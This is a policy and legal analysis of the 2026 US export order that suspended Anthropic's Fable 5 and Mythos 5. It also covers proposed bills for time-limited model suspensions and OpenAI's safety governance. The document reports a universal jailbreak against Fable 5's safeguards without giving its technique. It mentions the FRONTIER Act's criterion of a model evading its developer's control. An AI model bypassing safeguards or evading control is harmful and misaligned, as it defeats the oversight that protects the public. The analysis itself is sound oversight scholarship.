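The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls. It can avoid the delay of ordinary rulemaking by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies at once, with no hearing or public comment, according to Lawfare. The department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but was not previously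 known to have used one on a frontier model.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

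Under the order, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Checking passports at login would probably not have been enough, because many customers connect their own software to Claude. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a foreign employee's or contractor's access to the model through such software could also count as a deemed export.

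Lawyers disagree about whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. BIS told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Mayer Brown points out that Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had it. A clause in a separate proposal would bar directives like this one.

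The government's likely answer is distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the argument would succeed, because the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the controlled source code. Lawfare was more favorable, calling the order's legal framework "at least facially plausible." The order's weakest part is probably its reach, since Lutnick used a provision about particular countries' spies to restrict every foreign person, including Britons and Canadians on Anthropic's staff.

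### What Anthropic could do about it

Anthropic could apply for a licence, persuade the department to withdraw the order, or sue. In his letter, Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying the order, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they did not have to approve the order. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed this to a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). A licence for one customer could therefore have needed agreement from more departments than the order that cut off every customer.

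Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. Legion makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any ruling, so the legal question remains open.

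Much about the order's terms is also still unknown.

| Choice | What is known | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The Commerce Secretary, with President Trump's approval | Which other agencies had to agree |
| Trigger | Amazon's report, then calls from other companies | Whether a similar report about a rival's model would have the same effect |
| Threshold | An "unacceptable risk" of diversion to foreign military intelligence | What evidence met this test |
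| Clock | None, as the order applied "until further notice" | Whether anyone had to review it at set intervals |
| Default on silence | The models stayed blocked | How long a licence application could go unanswered |
| Burden of proof | In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy the government | What standard its safeguards had to meet |
| Renewal | On 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms | Whether he kept that right after 30 June |
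| Override | A court, in principle | Whether a court would find the order lawful |

On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about most of these gaps. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), is on Rep. Sam Liccardo's website. They asked for the factual basis for the order, the criteria for rescinding it and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published any.

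Officials gave two incompatible accounts of what would end the order. On 12 June, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026)). A day later, Sacks said he hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable 5 would then return to general release. Anthropic could work toward the second condition by retraining a classifier, but it could do little about the security of the government's networks.

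Anthropic eventually retrained the classifier, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new one blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. An official told Axios that various agency heads gradually approved the changes (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Lutnick's letter of 30 June also lists promises that go well beyond fixing the jailbreak. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable and future models".

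### What the suspension cost

Anthropic does not appear to have published a figure for lost revenue, but its pricing timetable gives some idea of the disruption. Premium subscribers were to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June and then pay by usage, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. After the model came back, Anthropic included it in most paid plans, up to a limit, until 7 July, which delayed the switch to paid credits by about 15 days. A company valued at $965 billion could survive this, but Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and investors now had to consider that the government could shut down its best product in an afternoon.

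Anthropic's other models stayed online, so most customers still had service, but of lower quality. According to TechSpot, Legion claimed more serious harm, saying that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Security teams complained that they had lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers did. More than a hundred executives, including some from Anthropic's rival Google, signed a letter saying that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

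Some burdens remained after the order ended. The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organizations and was still coordinating with the government about its other partners, including those abroad. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and a "significant" share of computing power.

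### Was Fable 5 treated differently?

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the order was not based on any systematic finding that Fable 5 was riskier than other models. He says OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities but drew a very different response, and asks whether officials were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

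Sexton's own evidence for the similarity is weak because he cites a comparison of the two models' coding ability, which is a poor measure of hacking ability. In more relevant tests, Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and several weaker models could identify the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could check it.

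There is still a reasonable case for treating Fable 5 differently from GPT-5.5. Behind its safeguards, Fable 5 was the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release. Bypassing GPT-5.5's safeguards gives access only to GPT-5.5. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that officials feared the jailbreak would give Fable 5's users Mythos-level abilities. Anthropic says that this particular technique exposed none of them. Two weeks later, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, but it did not issue an order with penalties.

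Sexton also complains that the administration never explained why it lifted the controls or what had made the model safe. This is only partly fair, because Anthropic described its new classifier in detail and Lutnick listed the company's commitments. But neither has said how strong a safeguard must be, so other developers cannot learn from the case what would keep their own models on sale.

### The case for acting first

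A working jailbreak can spread online within hours, so a government that gave a month's notice before suspending a model would often act too late. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* calls a fast, sweeping suspension "the conservative move", because the government can stop the export first and judge the technical merits afterwards. Anthropic had conceded at launch that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, so tests that found none before release could not rule one out later.

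Officials also say they did more than react to a rival's complaint. *Amazon CEO’s complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (Nairametrics, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that security researchers tested Amazon's claims independently and that officials asked for a fix or a withdrawal before they acted. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler told the House committee. He referred the committee to CAISI, the department's testing centre, for the technical assessment, which the government does not appear to have published. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the order is harder to understand.

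The need for speed justifies the first weekend of the suspension much better than the two weeks that followed. Testers can find out within days whether older models have the same ability, and Anthropic's engineers were already at the Commerce Department on 15 June. The need for speed also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had gone only to selected partners. One possible reason is that, according to Semafor, officials thought one of those partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too close to China. If so, a narrower order against that one recipient might have been enough.

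Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, about two fifths of the seven weeks that a leading model typically stays ahead. The suspension turned out to be moderate in length, but the order had no end date, so Anthropic could not have waited for it to expire. According to S&P Global, Kessler told the committee that any developer tempted to skip the voluntary process now knows that BIS can restrict who gets its models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

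## Bills in Congress for suspensions that expire

The export order against Fable 5 had no end date and came without a hearing. Members of Congress have since introduced bills that would let the government stop a model for a limited time. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

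Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Section 8 has no minimum revenue, so it would apply to a small company that had trained one such model. The Secretary could stop training, internal deployment or public release, or restrict only certain users, uses or means of access.

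### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of this harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

- given help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
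- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A model that helped 2,000 fraudsters steal $1 million each would probably fall outside the definition, because no single theft comes near $1 billion. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must be close, but the harm can be further off. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent next year arguably presents that risk today. A court might read the definition more narrowly, assuming Congress meant "imminent" to add a real restriction, but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a good argument.

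### From day 0 to day 135

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The order requires only a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, not a technical assessment. The Secretary must normally warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger leaves no time for that, the Secretary must explain why in writing and give the developer that chance promptly afterwards.

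The developer then has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must hold the hearing and issue a decision within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses seven days after the decision or 45 days after the developer received the order, whichever comes first, unless a final order replaces it sooner. A final order lasts 90 days.

Counting from day 0, when the developer receives the order, the longest possible holds without a renewal are as follows.

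| | Hearing sought on day 1 | Hearing sought on day 10 | No hearing sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision due | Day 31 | Day 40 | None |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 38 | Day 45 | Day 45 |
| Last-minute final order lapses | Day 128 | Day 135 | Day 135 |

In the middle column, seven days after the decision would be day 47, so the 45-day limit applies first. A developer that asks for a hearing immediately can therefore shorten the longest possible hold by a week, though it has less time to prepare. If it never asks for one, the Secretary can issue a final order as early as day 11. A quick decision also shortens the provisional order. For example, if the Secretary decides on day 12 and issues no final order, the developer can deploy the model again on day 19.

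At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill does not define "adequate". The Secretary also makes the final decision and can choose the official who runs the hearing, so the developer is asking the person who suspended its model to reverse the suspension. The bill requires a decision before a final order, but does not require that decision to go against the developer. Still, a court would probably overturn a final order issued after a ruling that the evidence was inadequate.

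If the Secretary misses the hearing deadline, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the decision is ready. If the decision is not ready by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary can issue another for the same activity only if the facts are materially different. A delay by the Commerce Department would therefore end the restriction on the model, whereas a delay by the FDA keeps a drug trial stopped.

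A developer can ask the Secretary to lift an order early. Every order must list the conditions for lifting it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed, and must answer a request within 14 days. But the bill sets no consequence for missing that deadline, so if the Secretary didn't answer, the model would stay blocked until the order expired.

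A developer that ignored an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison. In the earlier invented example, each day of delay cost the developer $3 million, so obeying would be cheaper than paying the maximum penalty. Relabelling the model would not avoid the order, which normally extends to modified versions and to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs.

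### No ordinary court review for 45 days

A developer could not bring an ordinary legal challenge in court while only a provisional order was in force. It could argue that section 8 itself violates the Constitution, but a claim that the Secretary had got the facts wrong would have to wait for a final order. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse on day 45 without issuing a final one, a judge might never hear that claim.

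This is the bill's most serious gap, since a model could lose most of its lead before a judge looked at the order. The sponsors had some reason to keep courts out at first, because a judge who suspended the order on the first day could defeat an emergency power before anyone had tested the model, but that would justify a delay of only perhaps a week or two. The Secretary must send every order to committees in both chambers of Congress within three days, which provides some check, but only has to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

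After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days but has no deadline for ruling, and the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. To win, the developer must show that the order is unlawful, "arbitrary, capricious" or an abuse of discretion. Judges applying this standard ask whether the Secretary's reasoning is coherent, not whether they would have made the same decision.

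In return, developers would get some protection from other parts of the government. Any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through Section 8. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. This protection might not have changed much for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request that was already unenforceable.

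### A verifier that can only raise the alarm

The Secretary may learn of a danger from an independent verification organisation, a private company that the Commerce Department licenses. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

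If the verifier concludes that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier cannot stop the model, and the Secretary does not have to issue an order or even reply. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office must at least decide within two weeks what to do about an alert from its scientific panel.

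The verifier also has to establish more than the Secretary, who needs to find only an imminent risk. The verifier must find both that the risk is imminent and that the model's safeguards are inadequate, and the bill treats safeguards as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might therefore hesitate to refer a very useful model that the Secretary could suspend.

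A verifier might also hesitate because the developer is its client. The bill counters that incentive by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. Verifiers would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe, but it is less clear whether this immunity would cover a developer's claim that a false alarm had cost it sales.

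The department would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and developers would then have up to a year after it licensed the first available verifier to hire one. Section 8 has no such delay, so for well over a year the Secretary might be able to suspend models but have to rely on incident reports, government testers and evaluators whom developers had chosen to invite.

### Fable 5 under the FRONTIER Act

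If the bill had been law on 12 June 2026, when Lutnick suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, he would have had to conclude that the jailbreak Amazon reported created a present or impending risk of an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The software flaws and demonstration code the jailbreak produced are weak evidence of such a risk. He would have had a stronger case if he could show that the jailbreak might also unlock Mythos 5's abilities, as officials reportedly feared.

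Anthropic's best defence was that other models on the market could do the same things, but the bill is ambiguous on this point. It covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available", and the public could already use GPT-5.5. But the bill's exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from a source other than an AI model of this kind. Anthropic would have relied on the first provision and Lutnick on the second.

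If the evidence was enough, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing. If it had asked on 13 June, Lutnick would have had to decide by 13 July, and the provisional order would have lapsed by 20 July. If it had waited until 22 June, the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July and a final order until 25 October. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, day 18, well before the provisional order would have lapsed in either case, so the time limits alone would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner.

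The requirement to state conditions for lifting the order would have mattered more. In June, officials disagreed about what would end the suspension. The bill would have required Lutnick to choose his conditions and state them in the order. Anthropic could then have submitted its new classifier and demanded an answer within 14 days. Lutnick would also have had less leverage to get promises about later models, because he could not lawfully have kept the order in force once the imminent risk had passed.

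Anthropic would have had a right to the government's evidence at a hearing, instead of the verbal account it says it received. Congressional committees would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, three days before four House members requested much the same information. The public might not have learned more, because Lutnick could have kept the provisional order unpublished.

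The FRONTIER Act would have weakened Anthropic's position in court. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech challenged the export order after 11 days, but under the bill it could have brought only constitutional claims until there was a final order. The bill would also have let the government suspend the models for Americans, whom the export order did not formally cover. It would have allowed, but not required, Lutnick to write a narrower order, such as one that exempted Mythos 5's trusted partners.

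Lutnick might also have avoided the bill entirely. His stated reason in June was the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, which is not the same as a catastrophic risk. If he had given that reason again, Anthropic would have had to persuade a court that his real concern was, in substantial part, a catastrophic cyberattack. Officials' comments about the jailbreak would have helped Anthropic, but the case could easily have taken longer than 18 days. A future Secretary who wanted to avoid section 8 would have a reason to describe a dangerous model as an espionage problem.

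### Thirty days at the NSA, or 72 hours

The American AI Security Act would require the government to review a model before release. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced it in September and introduced it on 10 November with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model and to information about its training, safety tests and planned deployment. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

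New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reported that Representative Gottheimer's bill would give the government 30 days to review a model before release, with one possible extension of another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model. Gottheimer said his bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and a 60-day limit and release by default fit that description fairly well.

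But the limit applies only to the review, and the developer would generally also have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. Blocking one kind of request might take a week. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody knew how to build, the release could be delayed indefinitely without the government ever formally refusing it. The length of the delay would depend largely on whether the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, let developers contest a recommendation.

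In its August blueprint, the advocacy group ARI proposes a much shorter emergency order. Senior officials in offices named by law could halt a model immediately, recall it or order specific safeguards. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did so, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, but only for a fixed period, whose length the blueprint does not specify. The government would need "substantial evidence" of severe harm that was already happening or about to happen.

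Under this rule, the government would have had to go to court over Fable 5 by the evening of Monday 15 June. A weekend is very little time to prepare a case about a new jailbreak, but the government would only have had to file its request by then. A judge would have seen its evidence weeks before the FRONTIER Act would have required anyone outside the department to rule on it.

ARI also proposes a second kind of halt, with conditions that each developer would write into its own safety framework. A dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate would stop further development or deployment until the dispute was resolved. ARI argues that settling the conditions in advance would reduce friction, but it sets no time limit for this halt and does not specify who may start a dispute.

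ARI's blueprint combines the shortest hold of the three proposals with one that could become the longest. If a government examiner thought a classifier blocked too few hacking requests and the developer disagreed, the emergency procedure would give the government three days to get to court. Under the rule on disputed safeguards, the examiner's disagreement might be enough to keep the model off the market for months.

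| | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act | ARI's blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | Commerce Secretary | NSA | Senior officials in named offices |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk | A planned release or substantial modification of a covered model | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Clock | Up to 45 days, then 90 | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | 72 hours |
| Default on silence | The order lapses | The developer may deploy | The order lapses |
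| How a hold can last longer | A new finding every 90 days | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | A court considers an extension, or a safeguard is in dispute |

### Who looks before the launch?

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to publish a report on a new model's risks by the time it launches the model, but nobody in government has to read the report first. The Secretary could suspend the model before launch, but only if someone had noticed a danger. The verifier's regular reports may be six months apart, more than three times as long as a leading model usually keeps its lead. The verifier must file an extra report if new information undermines its earlier findings, and the department can demand an assessment at any time, but a new launch does not automatically require either.

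The bill's supporters can reply that a review of every launch would delay many safe models to catch a few dangerous ones. In the invented example with a 2% chance of a serious fault, the break-even delay was 33 days. On those numbers, a 30-day NSA review would be barely worth the delay, and a routine 60-day review would be too long. The NSA would need to save its extension for models where the first 30 days had revealed a problem.

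The reply fails for models whose parameters the developer publishes, because a suspension cannot retrieve the copies that people already have. For these models, judging them before release is much more useful than being able to act quickly afterwards. Congress could combine the two bills by requiring an NSA review before an open release and relying on the Secretary's emergency power for models that stay on the developer's own servers.

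An emergency order is also useless if the developer cannot carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to maintain ways of suspending or shutting down advanced systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) in the Washington Examiner.

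### Renewal without limit

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could renew a final order any number of times. The first renewal could extend a hold to day 225 and the second to day 315, more than six times the length of a typical lead. By then the order would almost certainly be a veto in practice. The developer would get no new hearing, and the Secretary could rely on the same danger if it still existed. The rule against repeating a provisional order on the same facts does not apply to renewals.

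But under a fixed maximum, a model that could help kill thousands of people would become legal to deploy on a particular date whether or not anyone had made it safer. With renewals, the Secretary must at least make a new written finding each time, publish it, send it to Congress and defend it if the developer sues. The FDA has a lighter burden, since a clinical hold continues without any new finding. A better compromise might be to require stronger evidence for each renewal, so that a suspicion could justify 45 days but not a year.

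### An office that exists in a definition

The FRONTIER Act gives most of the technical work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whose duties include writing the rules, receiving incident reports and licensing verifiers (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*). But the Act creates the post only in its list of definitions, and none of its nine sections provides money for staff. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of their own registration. The department could build on its existing testing centre, but that has only $10 million a year and an acting head.

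A lack of staff would favour the developer until a final order is issued. Before any order, the danger might go unnoticed, and at the hearing stage, a missed deadline prevents a final order. After a final order, the shortage could hurt the developer, because one with a working fix could wait weeks for an official to check it.

The bill may discourage the department from developing good tests. Before making the finding for a final order or a renewal, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published, but if it has published none, no assessment is required. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice, so a political appointee could in principle suspend a model for 90 days against the judgement of the department's experts. Requiring the department to publish its methods by a fixed date, and funding the staff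 to develop them, would fix much of this.

### The end of this Congress

As of early December, neither the FRONTIER Act nor the American AI Security Act has become law. The House referred Gottheimer's bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees, and ARI's blueprint is a proposal that Congress could turn into a bill. Any bill that Congress has not enacted lapses when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next session.

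Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The original would block new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text, so the emergency power could still change. She may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

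Her party will be stronger in January, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. President Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" in September. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted, so they would need dozens of Republicans.

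## OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft, its safety committee and the attorneys general

Congress has not yet given anyone the power to suspend a model for a fixed time, but OpenAI has accepted several checks through contracts and agreements. It set up a review board with Microsoft, a major shareholder, and agreed to let outside experts check any claim that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The attorneys general of Delaware and California are entitled to certain information and regular meetings. Only a committee of OpenAI's own directors has a clear power to stop a release.

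### The review that Microsoft reportedly skipped

OpenAI and Microsoft set up the processes for their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, and Microsoft described them in an October 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The two companies agree on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or its use in a later product. Staff from both companies document how they looked for, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft then runs a separate safety review of each product it builds on the model.

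Microsoft's description does not cover who sits on the board, how many members must agree or what happens if they don't. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* called the details "opaque". It is therefore unclear whether the board could block a release, suspend it for a while or only give an opinion.

In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarizes an April 2026 investigation by The New Yorker. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

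Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, gave a similar account in May 2026, testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she did not think this model was a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful. Microsoft's 2023 paper lists GPT-4 among the models that went through the joint review. Both accounts can be true if the review came after the test in India, but that would mean users had tried the model before it was reviewed.

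OpenAI reportedly wanted to wait, but Microsoft already had the model and a search engine to put it in. Microsoft's paper mentions no penalty for skipping a review. If the contract had none either, OpenAI could only complain or risk its partnership with Microsoft, which it depended on for cloud computing.

A required review with no penalty for skipping it can still work ordinarily, because most teams will follow a required step if it takes little time or effort. It is much less reliable when a company badly wants to launch. OpenAI would have been in a stronger position if Microsoft could not get a working copy of a model until the board had cleared it, though Microsoft might not have accepted that as a condition of its licence.

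It is not clear whether the joint board still exists. The companies' last two major partnership announcements, from October 2025 and April 2026, do not mention it. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, so the same disagreement could happen again. OpenAI is in a better position to object now because it can sell its products through any cloud provider, but it has committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

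### A panel to check claims of AGI

Microsoft's early licence covered only "pre-AGI" technology, so Microsoft could have lost its rights to OpenAI's newest models if OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause's wording from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. He cites a report by The Information that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

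Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, an independent expert panel had to verify any declaration of AGI. Several contract terms depended on the panel's finding. The revision OpenAI (2026) announced six months later replaced most of those terms.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI shares revenue with Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
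| Microsoft can use OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
| Microsoft has exclusive rights | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Microsoft can use OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |

The panel had the right to challenge OpenAI's declaration. OpenAI would have had to convince the panel that the declaration was correct, but could have kept training, releasing and selling the model in the meantime. If the panel had rejected the declaration, the model would have stayed on sale and Microsoft would have kept its contract terms.

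Any delay would also have cost OpenAI money, because it owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel agreed. If OpenAI earned $40 billion a year and owed Microsoft 10% of it (both figures are invented), each month the panel took would have added about $333 million to the amount owed. The announcement included no deadline for the panel, no list of its members and no explanation of how the companies would choose them.

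All this protected Microsoft against an early or self-serving declaration but did little for public safety because, as *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* pointed out, a model can be dangerous well before it outperforms people at most jobs. If the $100 billion definition still applied, the experts would have been reviewing a profit forecast.

In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it had not changed. The April announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and makes the revenue payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. He is probably right about the revenue share and the exclusive rights, the two terms that mattered most commercially. It is less clear whether he is right about the research methods, because the full contract is not public and the old rule may still apply to them.

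In August, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of the year that he would call AGI. Under the 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI could have ended the revenue share if the panel agreed with it, but the payments would continue under the 2026 terms.

### The committee that can stop a release

OpenAI's directors have claimed final authority over releases since at least December 2023. The company's safety plan that month made management "the decision-maker" but let the board reverse its decisions, ETV Bharat reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023), the board could hold back a model even if management considered it safe.

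The Safety and Security Committee, a smaller group of directors, now has that job. An agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) sets out its current powers. OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, when it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also serve a stated public purpose. OpenAI's original nonprofit controls this company and appoints its directors.

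The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can require the company to take measures to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

A halt has no maximum length, and the committee does not have to meet any stated standard of evidence. That makes its power stronger on paper than the 45-day and 90-day orders in the FRONTIER Act. The power is not quite a veto, because the nonprofit's board could presumably reduce the committee's authority, though it would first have to tell the California attorney general.

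The committee is also part of the organization it restrains. Microsoft, a customer or a state official can ask it to halt a model, but the agreement gives them no right to force it to. If the committee decides that a model is safe enough, none of them can appeal.

To make up for this, the agreement requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity when they decide safety and security questions, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. Directors who followed this rule would count all the harm and leave out the company's lost sales. In the earlier invented example, that would raise the developer's break-even delay from about three days to 50 days, if the only remaining cost were the $2 million a day that customers lose.

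It is hard to check whether directors really think this way. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, counted ten directors on the nonprofit's board, of whom nine also sat on the company's board and six had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The tenth, safety committee chair Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not join its board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who served only the nonprofit.

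Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He said it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026) also reported the formal delays from the trial. Kolter was under oath and gave a specific number, though he had an incentive to present his committee as effective. Not For Private Gain, which otherwise criticizes OpenAI's oversight, accepts his testimony as evidence that the committee's power to delay models works. It is not publicly known which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

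As in merger review, requests for information can cause much of the delay, so counting formal halts would understate the committee's influence.

The safety committee can only halt what it knows about. Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board in her time did not have "a high degree of confidence that we were informed", according to Courthouse News. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Piedmont Exedra reported this as an assumption the lawyer put to an expert witness, not as a finding by the court. Both the testimony and the allegation concern the period before the committee got its present powers in September 2024.

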